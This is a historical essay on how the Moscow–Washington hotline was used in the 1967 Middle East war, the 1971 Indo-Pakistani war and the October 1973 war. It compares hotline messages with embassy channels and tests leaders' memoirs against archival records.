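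This move probably came too late to make Moscow back down, although some historians credit it with doing so. The written order, which an officer drafted from McNamara's telephoned instructions, is timed 11:22 a.m., and Kosygin sent his milder message nine minutes later. In those nine minutes, the fleet would have had to receive the order and turn, a submarine would have had to notice and report the turn, and Moscow would have had to react. Simon and Simon also conclude that the order went out too late to matter. An earlier call to the fleet is conceivable, but there is no record of one. The order was also cautious, since it limited the ships to moderate speed and kept them out of the waters nearest the fighting.

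The embassies and the UN mattered more. Rusk had warned Israel on the evening of 9 June that its position at the UN was deteriorating fast. Walworth Barbour, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, took that warning to the foreign minister, Abba Eban, hours before Kosygin sent his threat. American pressure on Israel had therefore begun before Kosygin's hotline message, although Katzenbach's meeting shows that the threat made it more urgent.

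By the time Barbour received the text of Katzenbach's warning, the Israelis had already decided that they needed an effective ceasefire. He attributed the decision to their worsening position in the Security Council, clear signs of American anxiety, and the danger of overextending themselves in Syria. In his judgement, Israel had delayed until it had the positions it wanted, to a "hair raising proximity to brink", and believed it had got away with it. On this account, the message of 10 June was at most one cause among several, and it influenced Israel only indirectly, through the Americans.

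A second indication of Soviet intentions came from New York. During the Council's session, Shevchenko warned an American diplomat, Richard Pedersen, that the crisis could go beyond sanctions into military measures. Shortly before the meeting ended, he added that the Soviet Union would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. Pedersen thought Shevchenko meant some kind of military aid to Syria, and found him anxious to avoid a confrontation. The warning was valuable because it suggested that Moscow's real limit was the fall of Damascus, and Israel said it did not intend to take the city. But Pedersen's report reached the State Department at 3:41 p.m., nearly four hours after the last hotline message.

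Simon and Simon find a similar case in Washington. Boris Sedov, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had orders to sound out an American official about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention. They met for lunch that day, after the crisis had passed. If the exchange between the leaders had gone badly that morning, Moscow would have had to act without anything Sedov might have learned. A fast link can push leaders to decide before their slower and sometimes better sources have reported.

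### Johnson's praise and a cooler verdict

Two weeks later, from 23 to 25 June, Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey. The hotline came up several times. Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said that through it they had "managed to alleviate the situation".

Simon and Simon find this only partly true. They place the opening message and the ultimatum of 10 June towards the revisionist end of their scale, the *Liberty* exchange at the peaceful end, and the messages of 6 June mostly on the peaceful side, though some were clumsily timed. They argue that the threat was reckless whether or not Kosygin meant it, and that the good outcome was due mainly to level-headed Americans. They conclude that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. Kosygin used it to inform, bargain, assign blame, gain time and threaten.

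That description of what the messages did is well supported by the texts, but the scale is a less reliable guide to motive. A government may issue an ultimatum because it wants to intervene or because it badly wants an excuse not to, and Kosygin's closing request for Johnson's views left him room to retreat. Simon and Simon acknowledge that nobody can settle what Moscow intended without better Soviet archives, and they recommend studying the consequences of its behaviour instead.

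Johnson's remark also calls for some caution, because he was talking to a guest whose cooperation he wanted and he cared about getting credit. During the war, Rostow had been suggesting to prominent journalists how important the president's role was, without mentioning the hotline. Johnson's claim holds up best for 10 June, when he could tell Kosygin within the hour what Washington was doing about Israel. Whether the war would have spread without the line cannot be determined from the messages alone.

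At Glassboro, Johnson proposed that he and Kosygin meet every year. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could always reach him over the hotline and need not wait for a crisis. Simon and Simon take this as a sign that he attached no special importance to the line, though it may have been a polite way to refuse. He was describing a looser use of the line than the Americans had wanted in 1962. But in practice the leaders kept it for emergencies and, by Simon and Simon's account, did not use it again for four years.

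## A short exchange: the Indo-Pakistani war of December 1971

The next known hotline messages date from December 1971, when India and Pakistan were at war. Washington and Moscow each sent one, and together they total about two hundred words. The two governments were already talking at length through another channel, so the exchange gives some idea of what the hotline added to other channels.

### Nixon's fear for West Pakistan

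Pakistan then had two halves, more than 1,000 miles apart, with India between them. In December 1970 a Bengali party seeking self-rule for East Pakistan won the national election, and in March 1971 the military ruler, Yahya Khan, ordered the army to crush the movement. Millions of refugees fled to India, which trained and supplied a guerrilla force to fight the Pakistani army. Indian troops crossed into East Pakistan in late November. On 3 December Pakistani aircraft bombed airfields in India, and the fighting spread to the western border.

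The Soviet Union had signed a friendship treaty with India in August, and during the war it vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the UN Security Council. President Richard Nixon sided with Pakistan. Yahya had helped him open contact with China, which also backed Pakistan, and Nixon did not want the Chinese to see him abandon a shared ally.

By the second week of the war, Nixon had privately given up on East Pakistan and now feared that India would move its army west and attack West Pakistan. Gary Bass's *The Blood Telegram* (2013) traces this fear largely to one CIA informant with access to the Indian cabinet. According to the informant, the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, meant to keep fighting until India had freed East Pakistan, taken a disputed part of Kashmir, and destroyed Pakistan's tanks and air force. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, went further, telling Nixon on 8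 December that the outcome could be "the complete dismemberment" of West Pakistan.

### A week of talks through the Soviet embassy

Nixon and Kissinger dealt with Moscow mainly through the back channel, their confidential contact with the Soviet leadership through the Soviet embassy in Washington. Ambassador Dobrynin was in Moscow that month, so Kissinger talked to the chargé d'affaires, Yuli Vorontsov. According to the State Department, Kissinger warned him on 5 December that US–Soviet relations had reached a "watershed".

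In *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* (2010), Luke Nichter and Richard Moss follow the talks day by day, using Nixon's secret tapes and both governments' records. On 9 December Nixon called in the Soviet agriculture minister, Vladimir Matskevich, who was visiting Washington. He told Matskevich that if India kept up its military operations, the superpowers would be heading for a confrontation. The next morning Kissinger gave Vorontsov a letter from Nixon to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, demanding an immediate ceasefire in the west. He also let Vorontsov copy out the Kennedy administration's 1962 promise to help Pakistan if India attacked.

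Kissinger presented that promise as part of a secret treaty commitment. Srinath Raghavan, in *1971* (2013), points out that no such treaty existed. The only formal agreement covered an attack by a communist country, and the 1962 promise was made in a diplomatic note. Moscow could not easily tell that Kissinger's description was wrong, and Vorontsov sent home an "Extremely Urgent" telegram in which he inferred that American aircraft carriers would move towards the subcontinent.

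On 10 December Nixon ordered the navy to assemble a task force around the nuclear-powered carrier USS *Enterprise* and send it from Vietnamese waters to the Bay of Bengal. The official purpose was to evacuate American civilians. That same day Kissinger met China's UN ambassador, Huang Hua, in New York. He promised that if China acted to protect its security, the United States would oppose anyone who interfered, and said plainly that he had come to suggest Chinese military help.

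By 12 December, Nixon had not yet used the hotline, but Moscow had already received an oral warning, two presidential letters, a personal message through a visiting minister and the text of an American promise to Pakistan. It also had good reason to expect an American fleet.

### The morning of 12 December

Nixon met Kissinger and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, in the Oval Office that Sunday, shortly before leaving for a summit in the Azores. On the tape Nixon asks, "Are we being over anxious on the hotline?" He decides they are not, because "all we're doing is asking for a reply".

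Haig then brought word that the Chinese wanted an urgent meeting. Kissinger was sure this meant Chinese troops were about to move against India. If they did, the Soviet Union might attack China, and he argued that the United States would have to back the Chinese. Nixon asked whether that meant "lobbing nuclear weapons". A little later he said, "That isn't what happens." The two sides had a hotline, he said, and "we finally just say now what goes on here?" This use of the hotline is very close to what the negotiators of 1963 had in mind. Nixon described it on the same morning that he approved a hotline message for a different purpose.

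After ten o'clock, Vorontsov telephoned with the reply Nixon was waiting for. He said Soviet officials had spoken to Gandhi, and her government had "no intention to take any military actions against West Pakistan". Answers to Nixon's other points would follow as soon as possible. Bass describes a plainly relieved Kissinger hurrying to tell the president. "Goddamn it, we made it and we didn't deserve it," he said.

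The hotline message went out anyway, at 11:30. In *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon (1971) acknowledged the "interim message" he had just received. He wrote that he had waited 72 hours for an answer before beginning "certain moves" in the Security Council that he could not now reverse, and that the Indian assurances still lacked "any concreteness". He stood by his letter of 10 December and proposed that the two sides keep consulting "through established confidential channels". He ended by saying that time was of the essence "to avoid consequences neither of us want".

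Kissinger and Haig had drafted this text, the Nixon administration's first use of the line. The "moves" were milder than they sounded. In the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, Kissinger tells Vorontsov that the United States was calling a Security Council meeting to ask for the ceasefire and withdrawal that the General Assembly had already recommended. Vorontsov, who expected results from the Indians within hours, asked whether the situation was really so urgent. Kissinger replied that Washington had promised to act by nine that morning and that the Soviet message had come too late. (Bass gives the deadline as noon, in which case Moscow had met it.) But Kissinger also reassured Vorontsov that he would find the Americans "more than cooperative", and said that they had needed to stand by their allies and had now "gone through the exercise".

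Kissinger also promised to send Vorontsov a copy of the hotline message straight away. The Soviet embassy therefore had an explanation of the message, and soon its text, by the usual route. Vorontsov could have passed on everything in Nixon's message to Brezhnev.

### The Soviet reply, and no third message

The Soviet answer reached Washington at 5 a.m. on 13 December, seventeen and a half hours after Nixon's message. The text in the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* (1971) is three sentences long. The Soviet leaders wrote that they had examined Nixon's message, were "conducting a clarification of all the circumstances in India", and would report the results without delay. Haig forwarded the answer to Kissinger in the Azores, commenting that they were "still in a holding pattern".

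At 3 a.m. on 14 December Vorontsov delivered the promised results to Haig by hand, in a much longer message written out in English, apparently at the embassy. All later messages in the published files also went through the embassy.

| Date | Route | From | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December | Embassy | Kissinger | Warns of a "watershed" in relations |
| 6 December | Embassy | Nixon | Asks Brezhnev to restrain India |
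| 9 December | Embassy | Brezhnev | Proposes a ceasefire and political talks |
| 10 December | Embassy | Nixon | Demands a ceasefire in the west |
| 12 December, after 10 a.m. | Embassy | Soviet leaders | India will not attack West Pakistan |
| 12 December, 11:30 a.m. | Hotline | Nixon | Calls the assurances too vague |
| 13 December, 5 a.m. | Hotline | Soviet leaders | Are seeking clarification from India |
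| 14 December, 3 a.m. | Embassy | Soviet leaders | Give "firm assurances" from India |
| 15 December | Embassy | Nixon | Draft letter to Kosygin on ending the war |

The best evidence that there was no third hotline message is a list the White House drew up for Beijing. The list, in the State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971), dated 17 December, covers what the White House had done about the war since Haig met Huang Hua on the 12th. It includes one use of the hotline, one brief Soviet note in return, and then only meetings with Vorontsov. Nixon wanted the Chinese to think him tough, so he had good reason to mention another hotline message if he had sent one.

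The list mistakenly places the hotline message after the New York meeting. The meeting began at 3:50 p.m., according to the CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971), more than four hours after the message went out. One later account could also suggest a further Soviet message. *The Freedom Laboratory*, Outlook India's review of Raghavan's book, says that Soviet leaders promptly sent Nixon a top-secret message warning against outside interference when the *Enterprise* approached. That may well be the message of 14 December, in which they complained of "demonstrative movements of naval forces" and which Vorontsov delivered by hand.

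### "To keep up the pressure"

In his memoirs Kissinger wrote that he and Haig drafted the hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Miller quotes the phrase as an example of a use the line's creators had not intended. The phrase is slightly odd, since Nixon had wanted a reply and Vorontsov had just given him one.

Kissinger still wanted more than Vorontsov's assurance, which did not cover a ceasefire or an Indian withdrawal and left open whether "West Pakistan" included the part of Kashmir that Pakistan held. India's foreign minister had spoken vaguely about "minor rectifications" to the border there.

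China was also an audience for the hotline message. Kissinger told Nixon that morning that taking a bold line "helps us with the Chinese", and five days later the message was first on the list for Beijing. He cared about Moscow's opinion for similar reasons. On 8 December, according to the State Department, he had told Nixon that if the Soviets kept their respect for the United States, "even if you lose, we still will come out all right".

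In the part of his memoirs that Time excerpted, Kissinger says that the hotline "worked more slowly" than the Soviet embassy's own communications. He chose it because he thought that using it conveyed "a sense of urgency" and might hurry Soviet decisions.

Kissinger does not explain why the hotline was slower. Its teleprinters could send Nixon's 150 words in under three minutes. Vorontsov blamed the delay in the Soviet answer on the time it took to get messages to and from Moscow.

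The hotline message probably did not speed up the Soviet reply. Brezhnev had taken about three days to answer Nixon's letter of 6 December. After the hotline message, Nixon waited seventeen and a half hours for a holding reply and nearly forty for a full one. But Moscow had promised a quick answer before the message arrived, and it was waiting for Gandhi's government to agree to terms, a delay that a faster link with Washington could do little to shorten. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1971), Haig complained to Vorontsov on 14 December that such delays "can only contribute to misunderstanding". He suspected Moscow of letting the Indian army settle the matter on the ground.

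Kissinger's memoir is also unreliable on the order of events that morning. He writes that the Chinese request for a meeting came just after he had sent the hotline message, but on the tape Haig brings it in earlier, before the Soviet assurance. The memoir's order makes the message look like the first step in a day of growing danger, when the White House sent it after the most reassuring news of the week. The Chinese threat also came to nothing, and Huang Hua did not mention moving troops when Haig reached New York that afternoon.

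### Did American pressure save West Pakistan?

Pakistan's army in the east surrendered on 16 December, and Gandhi ordered a ceasefire in the west for the following evening. Nixon later claimed that his signals and private pressure had saved West Pakistan. Kissinger wrote that India's restraint was "a reluctant decision resulting from Soviet pressure", and that the Soviets had applied that pressure because of American insistence, including the movement of the fleet and the threat to cancel Nixon's planned summit in Moscow. The National Interest's *In Defense of Kissinger* likewise holds that the United States "successfully deterred a major Indian campaign against West Pakistan".

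This is right only if India intended such a campaign, and the evidence that it did is thin. Raghavan reports that a general from the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected India only to hold its ground in the west, and that Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, also doubted the CIA report. Later information from the same informant suggested that Gandhi, unlike some of her colleagues, did not want to attack West Pakistan. According to Bass, the CIA thought India would need five or six days to move its airborne division west and much longer to move its infantry and armour. To break up West Pakistan, India would have had to destroy the Pakistani army there, which was probably beyond India's power.

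Some of Nixon's aides remained convinced that India had threatened Pakistan's survival. Samuel Hoskinson, who worked for Kissinger, told Bass that the Indians had seriously considered destroying Pakistan and that the carrier "stopped Madame Gandhi in her tracks". Bass also reports that Gandhi's advisers discussed whether the army could take a Pakistani city, and that the generals estimated this would mean about 30,000 casualties. The review in Outlook India credits Raghavan with "conclusive evidence" that India never had West Pakistan in its sights. That is probably too strong while the most sensitive Indian records remain secret. Nichter and Moss think the question can't be settled without Indian cabinet papers and the minutes of the Soviet Politburo.

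The evidence is much better that Moscow put pressure on India, and that American warnings were one cause. Raghavan finds that Moscow began to press Delhi as soon as it learned what Nixon and Kissinger had told Matskevich and Vorontsov on 9 and 10 December. On the morning of the 11th, Gandhi sent an envoy, D. P. Dhar, to Moscow with a letter denying any designs on Pakistani territory. Dhar found Premier Kosygin "shaking like a leaf" and urging India to finish quickly. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, went to Delhi and warned Gandhi's chief adviser, P. N. Haksar, that any sign of Indian ambitions in the west could bring the Americans into the war. Haksar then asked for "extreme care" on the western front.

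The American threats seem to have made an already cautious Indian government more careful in the west. In the east they had the opposite effect. India sped up its advance on Dhaka to finish before the *Enterprise* arrived. Pakistan's army chief of staff told his commander there to hold out because American ships would soon be in position. The ships entered the Bay of Bengal on 15 December but, according to the Pentagon, stayed more than a thousand miles from the port of Chittagong. Nixon had privately ruled out using them to fight.

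Almost none of this can be credited to the hotline message, because it came too late. Dhar had left for Moscow the day before, and Vorontsov had told Kissinger on the 11th that the Soviets were sending Kuznetsov to India. Nixon's message went out at 10 p.m. Delhi time on the day Kuznetsov saw Haksar. By then, India's first assurance about West Pakistan had already reached the White House.

### One traceable effect

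The message does seem to have drawn one direct response. Nixon had complained that the Indian assurances lacked concreteness. In their long message of 14 December, printed in full in the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, the Soviet leaders reported "firm assurances" that India did not plan to seize West Pakistani territory. They added that on this point there was "no lack of clarity to which you have referred". They were evidently answering Nixon's complaint with a somewhat stronger promise. They might have done the same if Vorontsov alone had passed it on, and two short texts do not show how much the choice of channel mattered to them.

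Even the stronger promise did not satisfy Haig, who wanted to know whether it covered Kashmir. Vorontsov said he personally understood it to mean no change in the existing lines. On 15 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he went further, telling Kissinger in the White House Map Room that the Soviet Union would guarantee "unconditionally" that India would not attack in the west or in Kashmir. He explained that Moscow could not say so publicly because that would mean speaking for a friendly country, and India was "not a client state". The most definite assurance of the crisis came in a private conversation, where Kissinger could ask what it meant and Vorontsov could explain why Moscow would not repeat it in public.

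## A partly published record: the October 1973 war

In October 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages about the war in the Middle East, eight of them over the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, count five hotline messages on 23 October and three on the night of 26–27 October. The other 22 messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels. Ten were letters and twelve were "oral messages", texts that a diplomat reads out or hands over unsigned.

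The war began on 6 October, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, land that Israel had taken in 1967. The Soviet Union flew supplies to Egypt and Syria, and the United States did the same for Israel. The Arab armies did well at first, but by mid-October Israel was winning.

Historians cannot follow this exchange as closely as the one in 1967. The State Department divides the American documents between two FRUS volumes, XV on the Soviet Union and XXV on the war, and gives some hotline messages in full and others only in a footnote. Simon and Simon count five messages on 23 October but describe only four. The main Soviet witnesses are Dobrynin and Viktor Israelyan, a diplomat who attended the leadership's wartime meetings. Both published memoirs in the 1990s. Much of the American story comes from Kissinger's memoirs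 and *Crisis*, a book of his telephone transcripts. *The October War and U.S. Policy*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr 2003), shows that Kissinger left out some awkward conversations.

The main messages from 23 to 27 October, with their routes, were these:

| Washington time | Route | From | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 10:40 a.m. | Telephone | Brezhnev, to Kissinger | Protests at Israeli attacks; proposes a UN resolution |
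| 23 October, 12:36 p.m. | Hotline | Brezhnev | Asks Nixon to make Israel stop |
| 23 October, 1:10 p.m. | Hotline | Nixon | Promises to insist on a ceasefire |
| 23 October, later | Hotline | Both | Three more messages, partly about the resolution |
| 24 October, morning | Telephone | Brezhnev | Complains of new attacks |
| 24 October, 1 p.m. | Embassy | Nixon | Passes on Israeli assurances |
| 24 October, about 10 p.m. | Telephone | Brezhnev | Proposes a joint force; may act alone |
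| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | Embassy | Nixon (in name) | Rejects the joint force |
| 25 October, 3:40 p.m. | Embassy | Brezhnev | Has sent 70 observers |
| 26 October, 1 p.m. | Embassy | Nixon | Leaves observers to the UN |
| 26 October, after 9 p.m. | Hotline | Brezhnev | Asks for relief for an Egyptian army |
| 27 October, 2:18 a.m. | Hotline | Nixon | Will press Israel; defends the American alert |
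| 27 October, 8:55 a.m. | Hotline | Nixon | Israel has agreed to a convoy |

Neither leader used the hotline on 24 or 25 October, the two days of the Soviet threat and the American military alert.

### Why the embassy was faster

Kissinger thought the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's own teleprinter link with Moscow, and the timings from 1973 show that translation caused some of the delay. Hotline messages arrived in Russian, whereas Dobrynin could telephone Kissinger, who had become secretary of state that September, and read him the embassy's messages in English.

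According to Kissinger's memoirs, Brezhnev's message of 26 October started to arrive shortly after 9 p.m. The U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* records that the White House Situation Room received it at 11:35, and Burr dates the complete translation to 29 October. The American answer was also slow. Staff faxed it to the Pentagon at 1 a.m., and it left for Moscow at 2:18, although a hotline teleprinter could type its roughly 400 words in about six minutes.

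Kissinger and Dobrynin could also talk by telephone. At 9:45 on the morning of 24 October, Kissinger rang Dobrynin and promised to find out who was breaking the ceasefire. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, Kissinger rang again at 10:10 to say that an American attaché would go to the Israeli army to check.

Speed was probably not the only reason. Nixon and Brezhnev had written to each other 55 times before the war and had met at two summits, so they already had a working correspondence. The most important bargaining took place face to face, when Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October to negotiate a ceasefire.

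### 6 October: Dobrynin and the "ticker"

Kissinger writes in his memoirs that on the first day of the war, as American officials learned that an attack was coming, he suggested that Dobrynin contact Moscow over the hotline to prove that "he had nothing to hide". The offer was odd because the line was for heads of government. Dobrynin telephoned Moscow through the White House switchboard instead. Simon and Simon interpret this as respect for the rule that only leaders used the hotline.

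A transcript of another call that day, published by the State Department, suggests that Dobrynin had a more ordinary concern, which was privacy. The fighting had started, and Kissinger wanted a quick Soviet answer to a ceasefire proposal. "If I could use the hot line," Dobrynin said. He then said that he had his own "ticker", the embassy's teleprinter, and that it was "open". Kissinger replied that the matter was no secret and joked about who might be listening in, and Dobrynin settled on the ticker. By "open" he apparently meant that the machine did not encipher its messages. If so, he thought of the hotline because it was private, and dropped the idea once privacy did not matter.

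### 23 October: the ceasefire fails

Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on a ceasefire text in Moscow on 21 October, and the UN Security Council adopted it the next day as Resolution 338. By then Israeli troops had crossed to the west bank of the Suez Canal and nearly cut off the Egyptian Third Army on the east bank. It is unclear who fired first after the ceasefire, but that night Israel moved large forces across the canal and finished encircling the Third Army.

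Kissinger was partly responsible for this. On his way home he stopped in Tel Aviv and told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would make "no violent protests" if her troops advanced overnight, while he was in the air. Burr calls this a virtual green light. Brezhnev did not know of the remark, but according to Kremlin insiders he suspected that Kissinger had "fooled us" by striking a bargain with the Israelis during the visit.

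His first protest went through the embassy, and Vorontsov read it to Kissinger over the telephone at 10:40 a.m. on 23 October. It contained the practical proposals, which were to send UN observers and to pass a second resolution returning both armies to where they had stood when the Council called the ceasefire.

The hotline message followed two hours later. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) wrote that Moscow was "shocked", and that the reason Israel had been allowed this "treachery" was "more obvious to you". He wanted "the most decisive measures" but did not say which. He added that he would like to believe Nixon's government would do everything to carry out the agreement, and that too much was at stake in Soviet–American relations. The hotline message added an accusation, a personal appeal to Nixon and a warning to what Vorontsov had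 already read out.

Nixon replied 34 minutes after the first copy arrived, in a message that Burr thinks Kissinger probably prepared. He promised that the United States would insist that Israel respect the ceasefire and would not let the settlement collapse. Simon and Simon describe him as taking full responsibility for Israel's actions. That is too generous, because according to the State Department's summary, he also wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire.

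In the later messages that day, Brezhnev pressed for new action at the UN, and Nixon accepted a second resolution despite reservations about the wording. The Security Council adopted it that afternoon as Resolution 339. The hotline messages may have sped up the resolution, although the proposal had come by telephone. At 4:35 p.m. Kissinger told his senior staff that the trouble over the ceasefire was a "little flap", and he did not mention that Brezhnev had used the hotline.

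That evening Israel gave a "solemn" pledge to stop shooting if Egypt did, and Kissinger passed it on to Dobrynin, but the shooting continued. As in 1967, the White House was giving assurances about an army it did not command, and this time Kissinger had also encouraged that army to keep going.

### How the letter of 24 October reached Washington

On 24 October Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, publicly asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. Early that evening Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would support a UN resolution bringing in American and Soviet troops. Kissinger urged him against it, and said that if the Soviets wanted a confrontation "we will have to have one".

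Just before 10 p.m. Dobrynin telephoned again with a letter from Brezhnev. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973) proposed that the two countries send forces to Egypt together at once. If Nixon found joint action impossible, Brezhnev wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He asked for an "immediate and clear reply".

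This letter did not come over the hotline, though popular accounts often say it did. Burr explains that Dobrynin's embassy received it from Moscow and Dobrynin then dictated it to Kissinger by telephone. Two days later Dobrynin told Alexander Haig, by now the White House chief of staff, that it had come "via our Embassy", as he noted in his *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (1973). The American copies also suggest this. Those of Brezhnev's hotline messages of 23 and 26 October have identical top-secret markings, and the first is headed "HOTLINE", but the copy of the 24 October letter has no classification marking.

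The confusion started within a day. On 25 October Nixon and Brezhnev cancelled public appearances within 15 minutes of each other, and reporters in Washington speculated that they had used the hotline, according to an agency report reprinted in Dawn's *Hot line activated* (2023). The mistake was easy to make, since the leaders had used the hotline two days earlier and would use it again the next evening.

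The published American text of the letter reads as if someone took it down by ear. It has "it is necessary to adhere without delay", where "act here" would make sense. It also has Israel "embarked on the road to defeat", where "defiance" would fit better because Israel was winning. The Security Council's October decisions are misdated to August. Burr quotes a copy with smoother wording, so Washington evidently had a better version at some point. But when Nixon later quoted the key sentence back to Brezhnev, his text had "act promptly with us" instead of "act jointly with us". The threat is clear despite these errors, but the hotline's rule that each side write in its own language was meant to prevent them.

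Kissinger also read a good deal into the greeting, "Mr. President", which he calls a "peremptory salutation" in his memoirs. The day before, Brezhnev had written "Esteemed Mr. President". Burr points out that Brezhnev was copying Kissinger, whose latest message had begun with a curt "Mr. Secretary General".

### The alert, and who ordered it

Kissinger and other senior officials met at the White House that night as the Washington Special Actions Group, the administration's crisis committee. At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered American forces to DEFCON 3. The DEFCON scale of military readiness runs from 5, for normal conditions, to 1, for imminent war. Level 3 put units with nuclear weapons on their highest peacetime alert. The group also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

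The officials had some reason to fear a Soviet intervention. Moscow had paused its airlift to Egypt, and they thought it might want the aircraft for troops. They also heard that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes in Budapest were preparing to fly to Egypt. JTA, citing declassified CIA briefings, reports that the agency had also detected a ship it suspected of taking nuclear weapons to Egypt, and says this triggered the alert. That goes further than the evidence, since Kissinger said in November that there was no "confirmed evidence" of such weapons in Egypt.

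Quandt (2023), who was acting head of the Middle East office on the National Security Council staff and attended most of the group's meetings, thought Brezhnev's threat was a bluff. He later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

Nixon was not there. He was trying to keep the presidency during Watergate, the scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's attempt to cover it up. Four days earlier he had forced out the special prosecutor investigating the scandal, and on the 24th the House Judiciary Committee began impeachment proceedings. According to Burr, Nixon did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day and took no part in that night's discussions.

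Nixon gave a different account in his memoirs, where he says he asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm response and thought that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) likewise says he received the letter late that night. At his press conference on 26 October, Nixon said he had given the order shortly after midnight, which was after Moorer's order. *An Implied Soviet Threat Spurred U.S Forces' Alert*, a November 1973 newspaper report preserved by the CIA, quotes officials as saying that he formally authorised the alert half an hour after it took effect. These timings make it hard to believe that he made the decision, though he may have approved of it.

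Kissinger thought Nixon's weakness had helped cause the crisis. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," he told Haig at 10:20 p.m., adding that the Soviets had found "a cripple facing impeachment". According to Israelyan, however, Brezhnev was reacting to desperate appeals from Sadat and a gloomy picture of the Egyptian army's position. Brezhnev himself added the sentence about acting alone, Israelyan writes, hoping to make Washington restrain Israel. Poor Soviet communications may have made things worse. By that evening the Americans were hearing that the front was quiet, while Brezhnev believed that the Israeli attack was still under way.

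Nobody in Washington asked Brezhnev what his letter meant. Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned Dobrynin almost every hour during the first half of the night, but only to ask that Moscow do nothing until Nixon's reply came. The reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., more than seven and a half hours after Brezhnev's letter. The crisis group had written it, and Nixon had not seen it. In it, the group refused a joint force but offered a few observers, and warned that unilateral action could have "incalculable consequences". The reply did not mention the alert, which Dobrynin learned about from American radio.

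Dobrynin complained bitterly about this to Haig. If the Americans had really felt threatened, he said, they should have warned Moscow in the letter, by telephone or through the direct link, which "precisely exists for such critical situations". He had a point, but the Americans' silence was probably deliberate. Kissinger writes that he wanted a response that "shocked the Soviets" into dropping the idea of acting alone, and explaining the alert beforehand would have weakened the shock. Haig told Dobrynin that both sides had raised readiness before without announcing it, and that the people who needed to notice had noticed. Kissinger also expected to keep the alert out of the news, but could not.

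### A link between leaders, with one of them absent

The 1963 memorandum required each government to deliver hotline messages promptly to its head of government, but it could not ensure that he read them or wrote the replies sent in his name.

This mattered in October 1973 because Nixon and Kissinger wanted somewhat different things. On 14 October Nixon urged Kissinger to make the Soviets some kind of offer and to tell Dobrynin that the American and Soviet leaders would reach a settlement. When Kissinger went to Moscow, Nixon instructed him to arrange for the superpowers to enforce a peace settlement together. Kissinger was shocked and did not comply. He wanted the United States to run the diplomacy and the Soviet Union to lose influence. On 1 November, in front of Meir, he told Nixon that "your policy, Mr. President, is to move the Soviets into a secondary position". Nixon replied that they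 had to consider Soviet sensitivities.

Brezhnev believed he had a personal understanding with Nixon. In a letter that Dobrynin (1973) copied into his *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Brezhnev accepted that Kissinger would "speak on your behalf". This arrangement depended on Kissinger and Nixon agreeing. On 24 October Brezhnev invoked "an understanding with you" to act jointly. The appeal went to Kissinger, who had just refused to pursue joint action when Nixon asked him to.

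Sending that letter over the hotline would probably not have helped, since Kissinger seems to have also drafted Nixon's hotline reply of the day before. Nixon himself might not have taken a softer line, given how he later defended the alert. On 28 October Brezhnev was still writing to Nixon about decisions that others had largely made, describing a "crisis of confidence" and damage to "the personal and mutual confidence between us".

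### How the confrontation ended

Brezhnev answered the alert on the afternoon of 25 October, through Dobrynin and Kissinger. *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973) gives the text. Brezhnev disputed the claim that Israel had stopped fighting, said he had sent 70 people to Cairo to monitor the ceasefire, and welcomed the American offer of observers as if it were an agreement. He did not repeat the threat or mention the alert. Kissinger was visibly pleased, and admitted that he had hoped for such a reply but had not been "completely sure of it".

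Nixon's press conference the next day left the impression that American firmness had made Moscow back down. This worried Haig enough to phone Dobrynin as soon as it ended. Moscow could have backed down only if it had meant to send troops. Israelyan says that no one in the Politburo intended any military move or expected an American military reaction. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, also concludes from Soviet documents that Moscow was managing the crisis badly rather than trying to gain an advantage. If they are right, the alert did not stop anything Moscow had decided to do, although it may have discouraged a later decision to intervene.

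Kissinger's statements don't settle the matter. On 25 October he told the Chinese envoy in Washington that Brezhnev's threat was a "bluff", but years later he said he had not seen it as one and could not have run the risk. Dobrynin recalls Kissinger conveying regrets in early November and calling the alert a "rash move", but an apology to an offended ambassador is not strong evidence either.

Brezhnev chose restraint, though he could have answered the alert in kind. Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, urged Moscow to criticise the White House publicly for whipping up nuclear fears and to demand an explanation under that year's agreement on preventing nuclear war. He wanted no one to think that the Soviet Union had yielded to pressure. Brezhnev ignored this advice in his reply. Dobrynin later told Nixon that preserving good relations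 had taken "a very difficult decision" on Brezhnev's part.

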